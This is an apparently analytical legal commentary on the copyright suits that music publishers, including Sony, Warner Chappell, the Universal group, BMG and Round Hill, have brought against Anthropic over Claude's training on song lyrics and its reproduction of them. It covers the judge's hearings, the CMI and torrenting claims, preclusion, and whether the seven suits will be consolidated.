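### The hearings of 21 and 30 October

Law360 reports that Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence on 21 October 2026. She said "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use and asked how to "slice and dice" the case.

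The publishers use the word "mashups" for answers in which Claude mixes their lyrics with other text, and compare them to unlicensed commercial remixes. They have a strong precedent in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. Judge Lee has to follow that decision where it applies, though she could find that it doesn't cover a lyric that borrows only a few words.

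She was less sympathetic at the hearing nine days later, on 30 October. According to Law360, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue.

Judges often test an argument in court and then accept it, so neither hearing is a reliable guide to the result. But at both hearings the judge was trying to divide the case into parts, which makes a split ruling more likely. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision by early December 2026.

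Any categories she adopts would be easy to apply to count III of the Sony/Warner complaint, which separates exact lyrics, altered lyrics and new lyrics that compete with the originals. An early decision would also give Sony and Warner Chappell time to adjust their evidence. The Universal group cannot do this because it finished gathering evidence in *Concord I* long before the hearings.

### Claims that survived in October 2025

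Judge Lee has ruled more definitely on what a publisher must allege. In March 2025, she dismissed the CMI claim along with the claims over Claude's users. The Universal group had not alleged specifically enough that Anthropic removed copyright notices on purpose, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

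The group added detail, and on 6 October 2025 the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss, allowing all of those claims to proceed.

On contributory infringement, she relied on the publishers' allegations about Anthropic's guardrails. They alleged that Anthropic built the guardrails after finding specific infringing answers, received a notice whenever a prompt triggered them, and studied cases in which they failed. If so, Anthropic knew which lyrics its users were getting. On vicarious infringement, she accepted that Anthropic profited directly, because it allegedly received payment both when customers requested the publishers' lyrics and when Claude supplied them.

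Those parts of the order matter little to Sony and Warner Chappell, who make no claim about Claude's users, but the part about CMI is more relevant to them.

On that claim, Anthropic disputed only whether it knew, or had reason to know, that removing the notices would conceal infringement. It said the publishers had shown at most that it wanted to remove the notices, not why. Judge Lee found it sufficient that the publishers alleged that Anthropic's founders had chosen Newspaper over jusText because it removed more, and that some of them knew from earlier research that language models memorise text and later "regurgitate" it. A model trained on pages with copyright notices might therefore have repeated the notices along with the lyrics.

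She distinguished *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where the authors had made only general allegations and the judge considered infringement by users. The music publishers, by contrast, accused Anthropic of hiding its own infringement. She found *Kadrey* closer, because the authors there had alleged that Meta removed CMI to stop its model from revealing what it had copied.

Sony and Warner Chappell quote the same messages about Newspaper and make the same accusation, so count IV should pass this test if Judge Lee applies it again. But she had to assume that the publishers' account was true. At summary judgment or trial, Anthropic can offer evidence that its staff wanted only to remove useless text.

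### The dismissal of 4 November 2026

The August 2026 motions in *Concord II* are a better guide to what Anthropic and Amodei will argue against Sony and Warner Chappell, because the claims are more similar. According to Music Business Worldwide, Amodei's lawyers said the Universal group had spent nearly 200 paragraphs on copying by other people without alleging that he copied anything himself. They argued that the group had described only contributory infringement.

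Anthropic answered the output claim by pointing to the lack of any example. It answered the CMI claim by arguing that the DMCA's ban on removing CMI applies only to complete works, here meaning full musical compositions, and that the publishers never alleged that Anthropic had any.

According to PayAuthors, the publishers replied on 31 August that a chief executive who authorises or directs copying is directly liable for it, and that Amodei had told employees to torrent from LibGen and PiLiMi. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* reports that they called the motions "thin challenges".

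On 4 November, the date set for the hearing, the judge granted at least part of both motions and let the publishers amend. Amodei had challenged only the direct torrenting claim against him, so the judge almost certainly dismissed it. The result for Anthropic is less clear, because it had challenged both the output claim and the CMI claim. Law360's description of the case as one about stolen lyrics fits the output claim better, but the judge may have dismissed both.

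The unchallenged claims, including those over training and the founders' alleged contribution to the torrenting, very probably stand. Sony and Warner Chappell could use the judge's reasons and any amended complaint from the Universal group to correct the same weaknesses in their own complaint.

The table applies the defendants' arguments to the Sony/Warner counts.

| Argument in *Concord II* | Matching Sony/Warner claim | How exposed the claim is |
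|---|---|---|
| Amodei copied nothing himself | Count I, against Amodei | Very exposed, since he allegedly directed others |
| No example of an infringing output | Count III, outputs only | Less exposed for older models, more for newer ones |
| No CMI removed from a complete work | Count IV | Exposed, especially over Claude's outputs |
| Not challenged | Count I, against Anthropic and Mann; count II; training in count III | Little exposed at this stage |

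**Amodei and count I.** Sony and Warner Chappell allege that Amodei personally had to approve new datasets, which gives him a larger role but does not mean he downloaded a book. Their best authority is an older line of Ninth Circuit cases, including *Transgo v. Ajac* (1985), which holds company officers personally liable for wrongs they authorise or direct. The Universal group made a similar argument and apparently lost, at least on the facts it had alleged.

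If the publishers lost this part of count I, Amodei would remain in the suit, because count II covers the same downloads. But count II alleges contributory infringement, which, unlike direct infringement, requires proof of intent, so the publishers would have more to prove against him.

On outputs and count III, Sony and Warner Chappell seem better placed than the Universal group was in *Concord II*. They can name songs that Claude reproduced, though the examples come only from older models.

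BMG has the same problem. In its October motion against BMG, Anthropic said all six of BMG's examples came from a 2023 declaration by the investigator in *Concord I*. Anthropic asked Judge Lee to dismiss the output claim only for models released after *Concord I* began, according to PayAuthors. If she agrees, Sony and Warner Chappell could probably keep their output claim for the earliest models and lose it for most of the 16 they list.

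The publishers' hope of finding newer examples in Anthropic's records may not be enough. Courts sometimes accept that when only the defendant has the facts, but anyone with an account can ask Claude for a lyric. One or two answers from a current model that reproduce lyrics would strengthen the claim more than lengthy argument. If the publishers have tried and failed to get any, the guardrails may be working, and the claim about newer models would be weak in substance as well.

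### *Doe v. GitHub* and the CMI claim

The biggest threat to count IV is *Doe v. GitHub*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of programmers' CMI claims on 16 September 2026. The programmers had sued over an AI coding tool trained on code they had published on the website GitHub. They said the tool broke the DMCA by reproducing their code without its licence terms and authors' names.

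Anthropic told Judge Lee about the decision the next day and later used it against BMG. According to PayAuthors, the decision treated a language model's outputs as new works, from which nobody had removed any CMI. A model that omits a copyright notice from its answer has not removed the notice from an existing copy.

This is binding precedent for every district judge in California, and it undermines half of Judge Lee's October 2025 ruling on CMI. She had allowed the claim that Anthropic distributed lyrics without their notices partly because nobody disputed that Claude's answers lacked the notices. Sony and Warner Chappell's claim over outputs now faces the same difficulty. They can argue that an exact copy of a song's lyrics is not a new work, even if most AI-written code is. That argument is strongest for word-for-word answers and weakens the more Claude changes the lyrics.

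The other half of the claim concerns the training data. Anthropic ran a program over a web page that carried a notice, and the cleaned text no longer had the notice. That is removal in the ordinary sense, and a ruling about outputs does not settle whether it was lawful. In the BMG case, Anthropic separately argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged that anyone removed CMI from BMG's own compositions during training.

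Sony and Warner Chappell may need to answer that question song by song. Anthropic's test page shows what Newspaper could do, but not what notice appeared beside a particular lyric when Anthropic copied it.

Anthropic's argument about complete works would cause Sony and Warner Chappell a different problem, because their best evidence of removal concerns web pages. A lyric website shows the words but not the music, so on Anthropic's view it never shows a whole musical composition. Sony and Warner Chappell also allege that Anthropic took sheet music, which contains both. They can reply that lyrics are protected on their own, and that Anthropic's reading would let anyone remove the songwriter's name from a page of lyrics without breaking this law.

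Judge Lee may decide much of this in *Concord I*, where Anthropic seeks summary judgment on the CMI claim, arguing that the publishers have not proved any removal. If the court finds that those publishers lacked proof, that would not necessarily defeat Sony and Warner Chappell, who could look for better evidence. A ruling that the DMCA does not cover this kind of cleaning would be much more damaging because it would apply equally to their case.

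### Who a judgment in *Concord I* would bind

A district judge's ruling is not binding precedent, even for the same judge in another case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Sony and Warner Chappell could therefore ask Judge Lee to reconsider anything she decides in *Concord I*. But a judge who has spent months on a legal question is unlikely to change her answer unless the new plaintiffs bring different facts or a better argument.

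An appeal could matter more, because district judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's published decisions even when the parties are different, as *Doe v. GitHub* illustrates. If the Universal group or Anthropic appealed on fair use, the result could settle the law for Sony and Warner Chappell even though neither had argued the case. They could still submit a brief as non-parties.

Parties normally have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, but a judge can ask the appeals court to take an important legal question early. A Delaware judge did so in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, after finding that Ross had no fair use defence for training a legal research tool on a competitor's case summaries.

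A case can affect later ones as precedent, and its judgment also binds the parties. Sony and Warner Chappell are not parties to *Concord I*, so under *Taylor v. Sturgell*, discussed earlier, they are normally free to argue every issue afresh, including those decided there.

The music industry's support for the Universal group should not change that. The National Music Publishers' Association, to which Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell belong, joined a proposed brief on the group's side, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, a page whose author helped with a brief for Anthropic. Submitting a brief does not give a trade body or its members control of the case.

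Anthropic is a party to the earlier cases, so it has less protection from their rulings. Issue preclusion, unlike claim preclusion, can stop a company that has lost on an issue from arguing it again, even against a new opponent.

The Supreme Court approved this use of issue preclusion in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979). A shareholder had sued Parklane over a misleading statement about a merger. Before his case reached trial, the federal securities regulator won its own suit over the same statement. The Court held that the shareholder could rely on that result, even though he had not been a party to the regulator's suit and Parklane would lose the chance to have a jury decide the issue.

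For Sony and Warner Chappell to do the same, they would have to show that *Concord I* involved the same issue, that Anthropic actually contested it, and that a final judgment depended on it.

The most immediate obstacle to preclusion is finality. The publishers asked Judge Lee for partial summary judgment on infringement and fair use, which would leave damages for later. Courts sometimes give preclusive effect to a ruling that is firm enough, but a judge can usually revise a partial ruling until the case ends. In the Ninth Circuit, a final judgment normally has preclusive effect even during an appeal, but it loses that effect if it is reversed.

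Anthropic could also settle. It settled *Bartz* before Judge Alsup's finding against its pirated library could become part of a final judgment after trial. As a result, the music publishers probably cannot stop Anthropic from defending the same downloads again, though they can use the *Bartz* evidence and quote the ruling.

The issues may also differ, since Anthropic could argue that it trained the newer Claude models differently and that market harm depends on whose songs are involved. A finding that Anthropic copied 499 songs would not establish who owns tens of thousands of others or whether Anthropic copied them.

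### The penalty for waiting

Even when those conditions are met, *Parklane* lets the judge refuse preclusion. The Supreme Court was worried about plaintiffs who stay out of a case to see who wins, then rely on the ruling if the defendant loses or bring their own suit if it wins. A judge should normally refuse preclusion to someone who could easily have joined the first case. The shareholder in *Parklane* probably could not have joined the regulator's suit.

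Sony and Warner Chappell are in a weaker position. The Universal group made its allegations about lyrics public in October 2023, and the court allowed new parties to join until 2 December 2024. Sony and Warner Chappell had the same interest in the question but did not join. Anthropic can argue that this is exactly the situation the Supreme Court had in mind.

Sony and Warner Chappell have two good answers to the argument that they waited too long. They sued before Judge Lee had heard the summary judgment motions, so they did not wait for the result. Joining the earlier case would also have been difficult, since they would probably have needed a competitor's consent. But by August 2026 they knew that a decision was coming, and staying out protected them from a loss. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable chance of persuading a judge that they waited too long on the training claims.

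Under *Parklane*, judges should also consider whether preclusion would be unfair to the defendant. Anthropic could not easily argue that it had too little reason to fight *Concord I*, where damages could reach $75 million and more suits were likely. It has a better argument from *Bartz*, where Judge Alsup agreed with it about training, because the Supreme Court said preclusion may be unfair if the defendant has won on the issue before. The publishers would answer that Judge Alsup's ruling concerned books and that the case involved no infringing outputs.

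A judge could well decide that preclusion is not worth the trouble. If Judge Lee has already written a long opinion on training with lyrics, Sony and Warner Chappell can ask her to apply the same reasoning without having to prove that Anthropic is barred from contesting the issue again.

### If Anthropic wins, loses or gets a split ruling

If Judge Lee rules that training on lyrics is fair use and that Anthropic is not liable for the outputs, the decision would not bind Sony and Warner Chappell, but most of count III would be at serious risk of failing. They would need evidence that the Universal group did not have, such as proof that they lost licensing income or that pirated text reached commercial models through synthetic data.

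Their torrenting claims would survive, but those cover far fewer songs. If Exhibit A had 700 songs, the maximum award for torrenting would be $105 million, compared with $3 billion for training on 20,000. Anthropic would risk much less at trial, and Sony and Warner Chappell would have a weaker position in settlement talks.

A clear loss for Anthropic would reverse that position. Sony and Warner Chappell could ask for the same ruling on fair use and concentrate on proving ownership and copying for each song, which would still take a lot of work. Anthropic would probably appeal. The ruling might also affect damages. Anthropic can now say it reasonably relied on *Bartz* when it trained Claude on lyrics, but that argument would be weaker for any model it trained after losing.

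A split ruling could affect the two groups of publishers differently. If Judge Lee found that training was fair use but that Anthropic infringed when Claude reproduced exact lyrics, the Universal group could still recover for all 499 of its songs, because it says it has an infringing output for each. Sony and Warner Chappell have identified only a handful of outputs, from older models. For the rest of their tens of thousands of songs, they would have to find examples in Anthropic's records or produce new ones.

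The opposite split would suit Sony and Warner Chappell better. Judge Lee might find that training infringes because AI-written lyrics dilute the market, but that users are responsible for what they ask Claude to reproduce. The two publishers would lose their output claim and have no claim over users to replace it. But they say Anthropic trained Claude on every song in Exhibit B, so the training claim alone could support an award for each one.

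Judge Lee could also deny both fair use motions because the facts about market harm are in dispute. *Concord I* would then go to trial on that question, unless the parties settled. Sony and Warner Chappell would have to prepare their evidence without knowing how she views the law, though they could see how a jury responds to the Universal group's witnesses before calling their own.

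## How the court has grouped the cases and whether it will merge them

Judge Lee now has seven music suits against Anthropic, and each is still a separate case. Since February 2026 she has taken on the later suits as related cases. In the spring, when she had three of the suits, she paused all three for about 90 days. No party appears to have asked her to consolidate any of them.

### How *Concord II* and BMG reached Judge Lee

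The Northern District of California assigns most new civil cases to judges at random, so suits about the same events can start before different judges. Civil Local Rule 3-12 lets the court assign related cases to the same judge. Two cases are related if they "concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction, or event" and if having different judges would probably cause "unduly burdensome duplication of labor and expense or conflicting results". An overlap in events can be enough to meet the first condition.

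A party that thinks two cases may be related must promptly say so in the lowest-numbered case, and the judge in that case decides whether they are. The lowest-numbered music suit is *Concord I*, so the later suits are officially related to it, even those that have more in common with *Concord II*.

*Concord II* went first to Judge Rita Lin. Judge Lee took it over on 18 February 2026, as Anthropic had wanted, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores minor win* (2026). Lee's *Related Case Order* (2026), a one-page form, marks the cases as related without explanation. The order moved the case to her and required the lawyers to reschedule any hearings already on the calendar.

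BMG's suit joined the group in March or April. BMG requested this itself and nobody opposed it, according to Round Hill Music's *Opposition to Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026). Anthropic supported the request, telling Judge Lee that the roughly 500 compositions in BMG's suit were also at issue in one or the other of the *Concord* cases.

### The pause of April 2026

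On 24 April Judge Lee paused all three suits. Chat GPT Is Eating the World pointed out that she did so on her own initiative, since Anthropic had asked her to pause only *Concord II*.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) gives the judge's reasons for the pause. The court had received two more cases within two months, both overlapping with *Concord I*. That same week, the Universal group had tried to drop its claims about Claude's users from *Concord I*, although the parties were already writing summary judgment briefs. She expected a pause to save the court and the parties work and "facilitate coordination between the related actions".

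The lawyers still had plenty to do. Judge Lee told them to:

- settle by 15 May how the Universal group would withdraw the claims about users from *Concord I*, and discuss withdrawing a nearly identical claim from *Concord II*;
- keep negotiating over evidence orders by Magistrate Judge van Keulen that one side had challenged, and report by 22 May;
- propose by 22 May a way to handle the 20,000 songs in *Concord II*;
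- report by 22 May, in all three cases, on how to coordinate them and on any disputes about who owned which songs.

She suggested litigating "prioritized or representative works" first and leaving the rest of the 20,000 songs for later. She compared this to a bellwether plan, which courts use for thousands of similar claims, such as those over a faulty medical device. The court tries a few claims first, and the results help both sides estimate what the others are worth. The parties in *Concord II* might, for example, litigate 200 songs and use the outcome to settle the rest. The outcome would not normally decide the other songs unless the parties agreed that it should. The Sony/Warner suit, with tens of thousands of songs, will need a similar plan.

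The ownership question arose because BMG's songs overlapped with the Universal group's, and Anthropic had suggested that the plaintiffs might disagree about who owned what. If two publishers claim the same share of a song, a court must decide who owns it before awarding either of them damages for that share. Judge Lee asked whether she could rule on summary judgment in *Concord I* before resolving any such disputes. She heard those motions in October, so the disputes did not delay the hearing.

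In the same order, she refused to pause *Concord II* indefinitely, as Anthropic had asked. She wrote that the suit included claims and legal theories missing from *Concord I*, and that the parties should gather evidence on them whatever happened in the older case. Her reasoning applies equally to Sony and Warner Chappell's torrenting claims.

The pause ended when the new deadlines arrived, beginning with filings in *Concord I* due on 27 July. The summary judgment hearing in that case moved from 15 July to 21 October. The defendants in *Concord II* had until 3 August to answer the complaint or ask for dismissal, and Anthropic had until 17 August to do the same in BMG's case. Judge Lee also set a conference for 2 September on coordinating the three suits. By that date, Round Hill, Sony and Warner Chappell had also sued.

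### Round Hill's objection to joining the group

Round Hill made the most detailed argument against grouping the cases. On 17 August it sued Anthropic over 500 compositions and also sued Suno, whose AI service generates complete songs with vocals and instruments. The Suno suit also names Bright Data, which allegedly helped Suno collect recordings from the internet. The court gave the Anthropic case to Judge Charles Breyer and the Suno case to Judge Lin. On 20 August Round Hill asked for one judge to hear both.

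Four days later, Anthropic objected in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Civil Local Rule 7-11 Administrative Motion* (2026), saying the two suits had little in common except the plaintiff. Claude produces text, while Suno produces audio. Round Hill alleged that Suno took recordings from streaming services with Bright Data's tools, whereas Anthropic allegedly took text from web archives and pirated books. Both complaints mention YouTube, but the one against Anthropic refers to a dataset of subtitle text. Anthropic argued that if training on online material were enough to relate two cases, almost every AI copyright suit in the district would be related.

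It also cited *Cambronne v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2026. The plaintiff there had sued five AI companies together, and another judge in the district split the suit because each company had trained on a different mix of data at different times.

On 25 August, Anthropic asked Judge Lee to take the Round Hill case. Its *Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026) compares the complaints in detail. Round Hill's complaint names the same datasets, pirate libraries and text-cleaning program as the other publishers' complaints, and quotes the same staff remark about "useless junk". It also describes the *Concord* and BMG suits as related.

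Anthropic admitted that Round Hill's songs were different from the 22,223 in the three earlier suits, but said the difference mattered little because most of the evidence would be about how Anthropic trains its models. It got the 22,223 figure by adding the lists from those suits together, so it counted some songs more than once.

Round Hill replied on 28 August, the day Sony and Warner Chappell sued. It said its two suits, against Anthropic and Suno, had the same plaintiffs, songs and starting date. Round Hill took a passage from Anthropic's motion, replaced "Anthropic" with "Suno", and said the description still fitted. For example, both complaints accuse the defendant of reproducing the lyrics to James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)", so different judges might reach different conclusions about the same song.

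Round Hill also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When BMG's case came up, Anthropic had argued that the suits belonged together because they involved the same songs, but now it said the songs did not have to match. In 2024, Anthropic had wanted *Bartz* and *Concord I* before one judge partly because they were at a similar stage. Judge Lee had refused, even though Anthropic was the defendant in both. *Concord I* had since reached summary judgment, while Round Hill's suit was eleven days old.

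Round Hill argued that BMG was a poor comparison because BMG and Concord had merged in the month BMG asked to join the group. But the merger was not yet complete. Music Business Worldwide reported that the companies expected to complete it in the last quarter of 2026.

Round Hill's best point was the difference in how far the cases had progressed, but it applied only to *Concord I*. *Concord II* and BMG were still at the complaint and motion-to-dismiss stage, so Round Hill could gather evidence alongside them. Its point about the songs was weaker. Its proof that it owns "I Got You" is mostly contracts and registrations, which it can show to two judges with little trouble. The evidence about how Anthropic built Claude will be far more expensive to collect, and most of it would be useless against Suno.

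Anthropic exaggerated one difference by presenting the Suno suit as a dispute over sound recordings, although Round Hill also accused Suno of training on lyrics and reproducing them. Anthropic still had the better argument. Judge Lee agreed to take the case, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee agrees with Anthropic's position in relating Round Hill Music* (2026), posted on the day of the conference.

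### Why the Sony/Warner suit met the test

Deciding whether to relate the Sony/Warner suit was much easier. The suit seems to have gone first to Judge Edward Chen, whose photograph accompanied Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music had addressed their complaint to the San Jose division, where Judge Lee sits, so they may have expected her to get the case. She had it by 9 September, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee relates Sony Music v. Anthropic to Concord Music v. Anthropic*.

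The suit meets the first condition of Rule 3-12 because it overlaps with *Concord II*. Both suits name Anthropic, Amodei and Mann as defendants and concern the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads. The plaintiffs are different, and most of the songs probably are too, but Judge Lee had just accepted both differences in Round Hill's case.

The second condition was also easy to meet. If two judges had handled the cases, Mann could have faced separate disputes over the same messages. One judge might also have held that Amodei infringed directly by ordering the downloads, while the other dismissed that claim. The overlap with *Concord I* is smaller because that case has no torrenting claim or individual defendants, but the suits share the questions about training and copyright notices.

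| Suit | Earlier judge | Related to *Concord I* |
|---|---|---|
| *Concord II* | Rita Lin | 18 February 2026 |
| BMG | — | March or April 2026 |
| Round Hill | Charles Breyer | By 2 September 2026 |
| Sony/Warner | Apparently Edward Chen | By 9 September 2026 |
| Reservoir | — | Between 21 October and early December 2026 |
| ABG EPE IP | — | Same order as Reservoir |

ABG EPE IP, a company that holds rights connected with Elvis Presley, filed the seventh suit. Judge Lee now has eleven AI copyright cases, the third most of any federal judge, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

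### The present schedule

The Sony/Warner complaint has not changed since the publishers filed it in August. After Judge Lee dismissed parts of *Concord II* on 4 November, the parties in the newer suits proposed to wait while the Universal group amended its complaint and Anthropic challenged it again, and she agreed. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that the plaintiffs in the newer suits cannot amend their complaints, and Anthropic cannot move to dismiss them, until she rules on that challenge.

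This spares the parties from arguing the same points in several cases at once. It also means Sony and Warner Chappell cannot yet add songs to their lists or add examples of newer Claude models reproducing lyrics. But they will see what Judge Lee thinks of the Universal group's next attempt before they rewrite anything. Oppenheim + Zebrak can draft that attempt with both sets of clients in mind. Round Hill has its own lawyers, who will have less influence over the arguments Judge Lee hears first.

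Some work on the suit continues. Round Hill, Sony Music Publishing and Anthropic have filed a joint case management statement, which describes how they would like to run the case. They agree on a first phase of evidence gathering, coordinated with Judge Lee's expected summary judgment ruling in *Concord I*. She can accept or change their plan. No trial date for the Sony/Warner suit has emerged.

It is also unclear when Judge Lee will rule in *Concord I*. Judge Alsup decided fair use in *Bartz* less than six weeks after the hearing. In April, Chat GPT Is Eating the World assumed Judge Lee would take two months, which would put the ruling at about 21 December, but warned that she might not rule until 2027. She has since held a second hearing, on 30 October, so 2027 looks more likely.

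It is less certain whether the agreed pause also covers BMG. If it does, the February hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss part of BMG's suit could move.

Judge Lee's acceptance of this pause is consistent with her refusal in April, when Anthropic wanted to stop *Concord II* completely, possibly for years, over the publishers' objection. Here both sides agreed to wait for one ruling, and they plan to gather evidence in the meantime.

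### What more the court could do

The easiest next step would be to share evidence more widely. Federal rules normally limit a witness's pretrial testimony to one seven-hour day. Judge Lee could allow two or three days with Mann, divide the time among the publishers' lawyers and let every case use the transcript. She could also let the newer plaintiffs see confidential documents that Anthropic has handed over in *Concord I*, subject to the same secrecy rules.

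She could also pause the newer suits completely until she rules on fair use, but that would postpone their torrenting claims, a delay she objected to in April.

To go further, the judge would have to use Rule 42(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers cases before the same court that share a question of law or fact. The rule lets a judge hold a joint hearing or trial on any of the issues, consolidate the cases, or make other orders that avoid unnecessary cost or delay. The judge does not need the parties' consent. In *Huene v. United States* (1984), the Ninth Circuit said a judge should weigh the time and effort that consolidation would save against any inconvenience, delay or expense it would cause.

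Judges often consolidate cases only for pretrial work. If that happened here, Sony, Warner Chappell and the Universal group might file joint briefs and follow one timetable but have separate trials. In a joint trial, the same jury would hear all the publishers' claims but could reach a different verdict for each publisher.

Under *Hall v. Hall*, consolidated cases remain separate, including for judgments and appeals. In that case, a judge held one trial for two consolidated suits between a brother and sister in a family property dispute. One suit ended in a judgment, but the judge ordered a new trial in the other. The Supreme Court held that the sister could appeal the finished case immediately. It also said that judges may still consolidate cases for "all purposes" in appropriate circumstances, but did not explain what that would mean for appeals.

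If Judge Lee consolidated *Concord II* with the Sony/Warner suit and the Universal group's case finished first, the losing side could normally appeal without waiting for the Sony/Warner case to end. Consolidation alone would not force the publishers to settle together.

The federal panel that groups similar cases from different districts has no role here, because all seven music suits against Anthropic are already in the Northern District of California. Under section 1407 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, the panel of seven judges can send such cases to one judge for pretrial work, and any still pending afterwards return to their original courts for trial. The panel grouped copyright suits against OpenAI from California and New York this way, and they are now before a judge in New York. It could become relevant to the music suits if another publisher sued elsewhere, as the Universal group first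 did in Nashville, though an ordinary transfer might be enough then too.

### Which cases could merge

*Concord I* will almost certainly remain separate. Its parties have finished gathering evidence and argued summary judgment, while Sony and Warner Chappell are only starting. Merging the cases would either delay the older one considerably or leave Sony and Warner Chappell relying on evidence that other publishers chose. Judge Lee could still use her work on *Concord I* in the newer suits.

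*Concord II* and the Sony/Warner suit are the best candidates for consolidation. They have the same three defendants, much the same claims and the same lead law firm, and neither has moved far beyond the complaint. The same witnesses will have to explain the downloads in both cases.

But Judge Lee can get most of those benefits by coordinating the suits, and consolidation would add complications. The Universal group may have to litigate whether *Concord I* bars its torrenting claims, an issue that hardly concerns Sony and Warner Chappell. The two groups would also have to prove ownership of tens of thousands of different songs. If both claimed the same share of a song, Oppenheim + Zebrak could not argue for one client against the other, so at least one would need another firm for that dispute.

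BMG, Round Hill and Reservoir have less reason to combine their cases with either suit. They have sued only Anthropic, not Amodei and Mann, who could object to a trial that was largely about other publishers' claims against the company. BMG and Round Hill also have their own lawyers, and Round Hill did not want to be in the group. BMG could come to favor combining the cases once its merger with Concord is complete, because the new company might prefer one legal team and one case.

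The most plausible kind of merger is a joint trial limited to torrenting. One jury could decide what Mann downloaded, what BitTorrent uploaded and what Amodei approved, and leave ownership and damages for later. Anthropic might want this because it would have to win only once. With separate trials, a loss in the first could bind Anthropic in the second, but a win would not bind the other publishers. Sony and Warner Chappell therefore have a reason to resist a joint trial, and any such trial is a long way off.

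All seven suits will most likely stay separate before Judge Lee, with shared evidence and staggered schedules. The first ruling on training would come in *Concord I*, and the first on the newer complaints in *Concord II*. Judge Lee has had at least three of these cases since April and has repeatedly asked the parties about coordinating them. Sony, Round Hill and Anthropic have also proposed a plan that depends on separate cases moving in sequence. She may still consolidate *Concord II* and the Sony/Warner suit for pretrial work, but she is very unlikely to combine all the publishers' suits into a single case.
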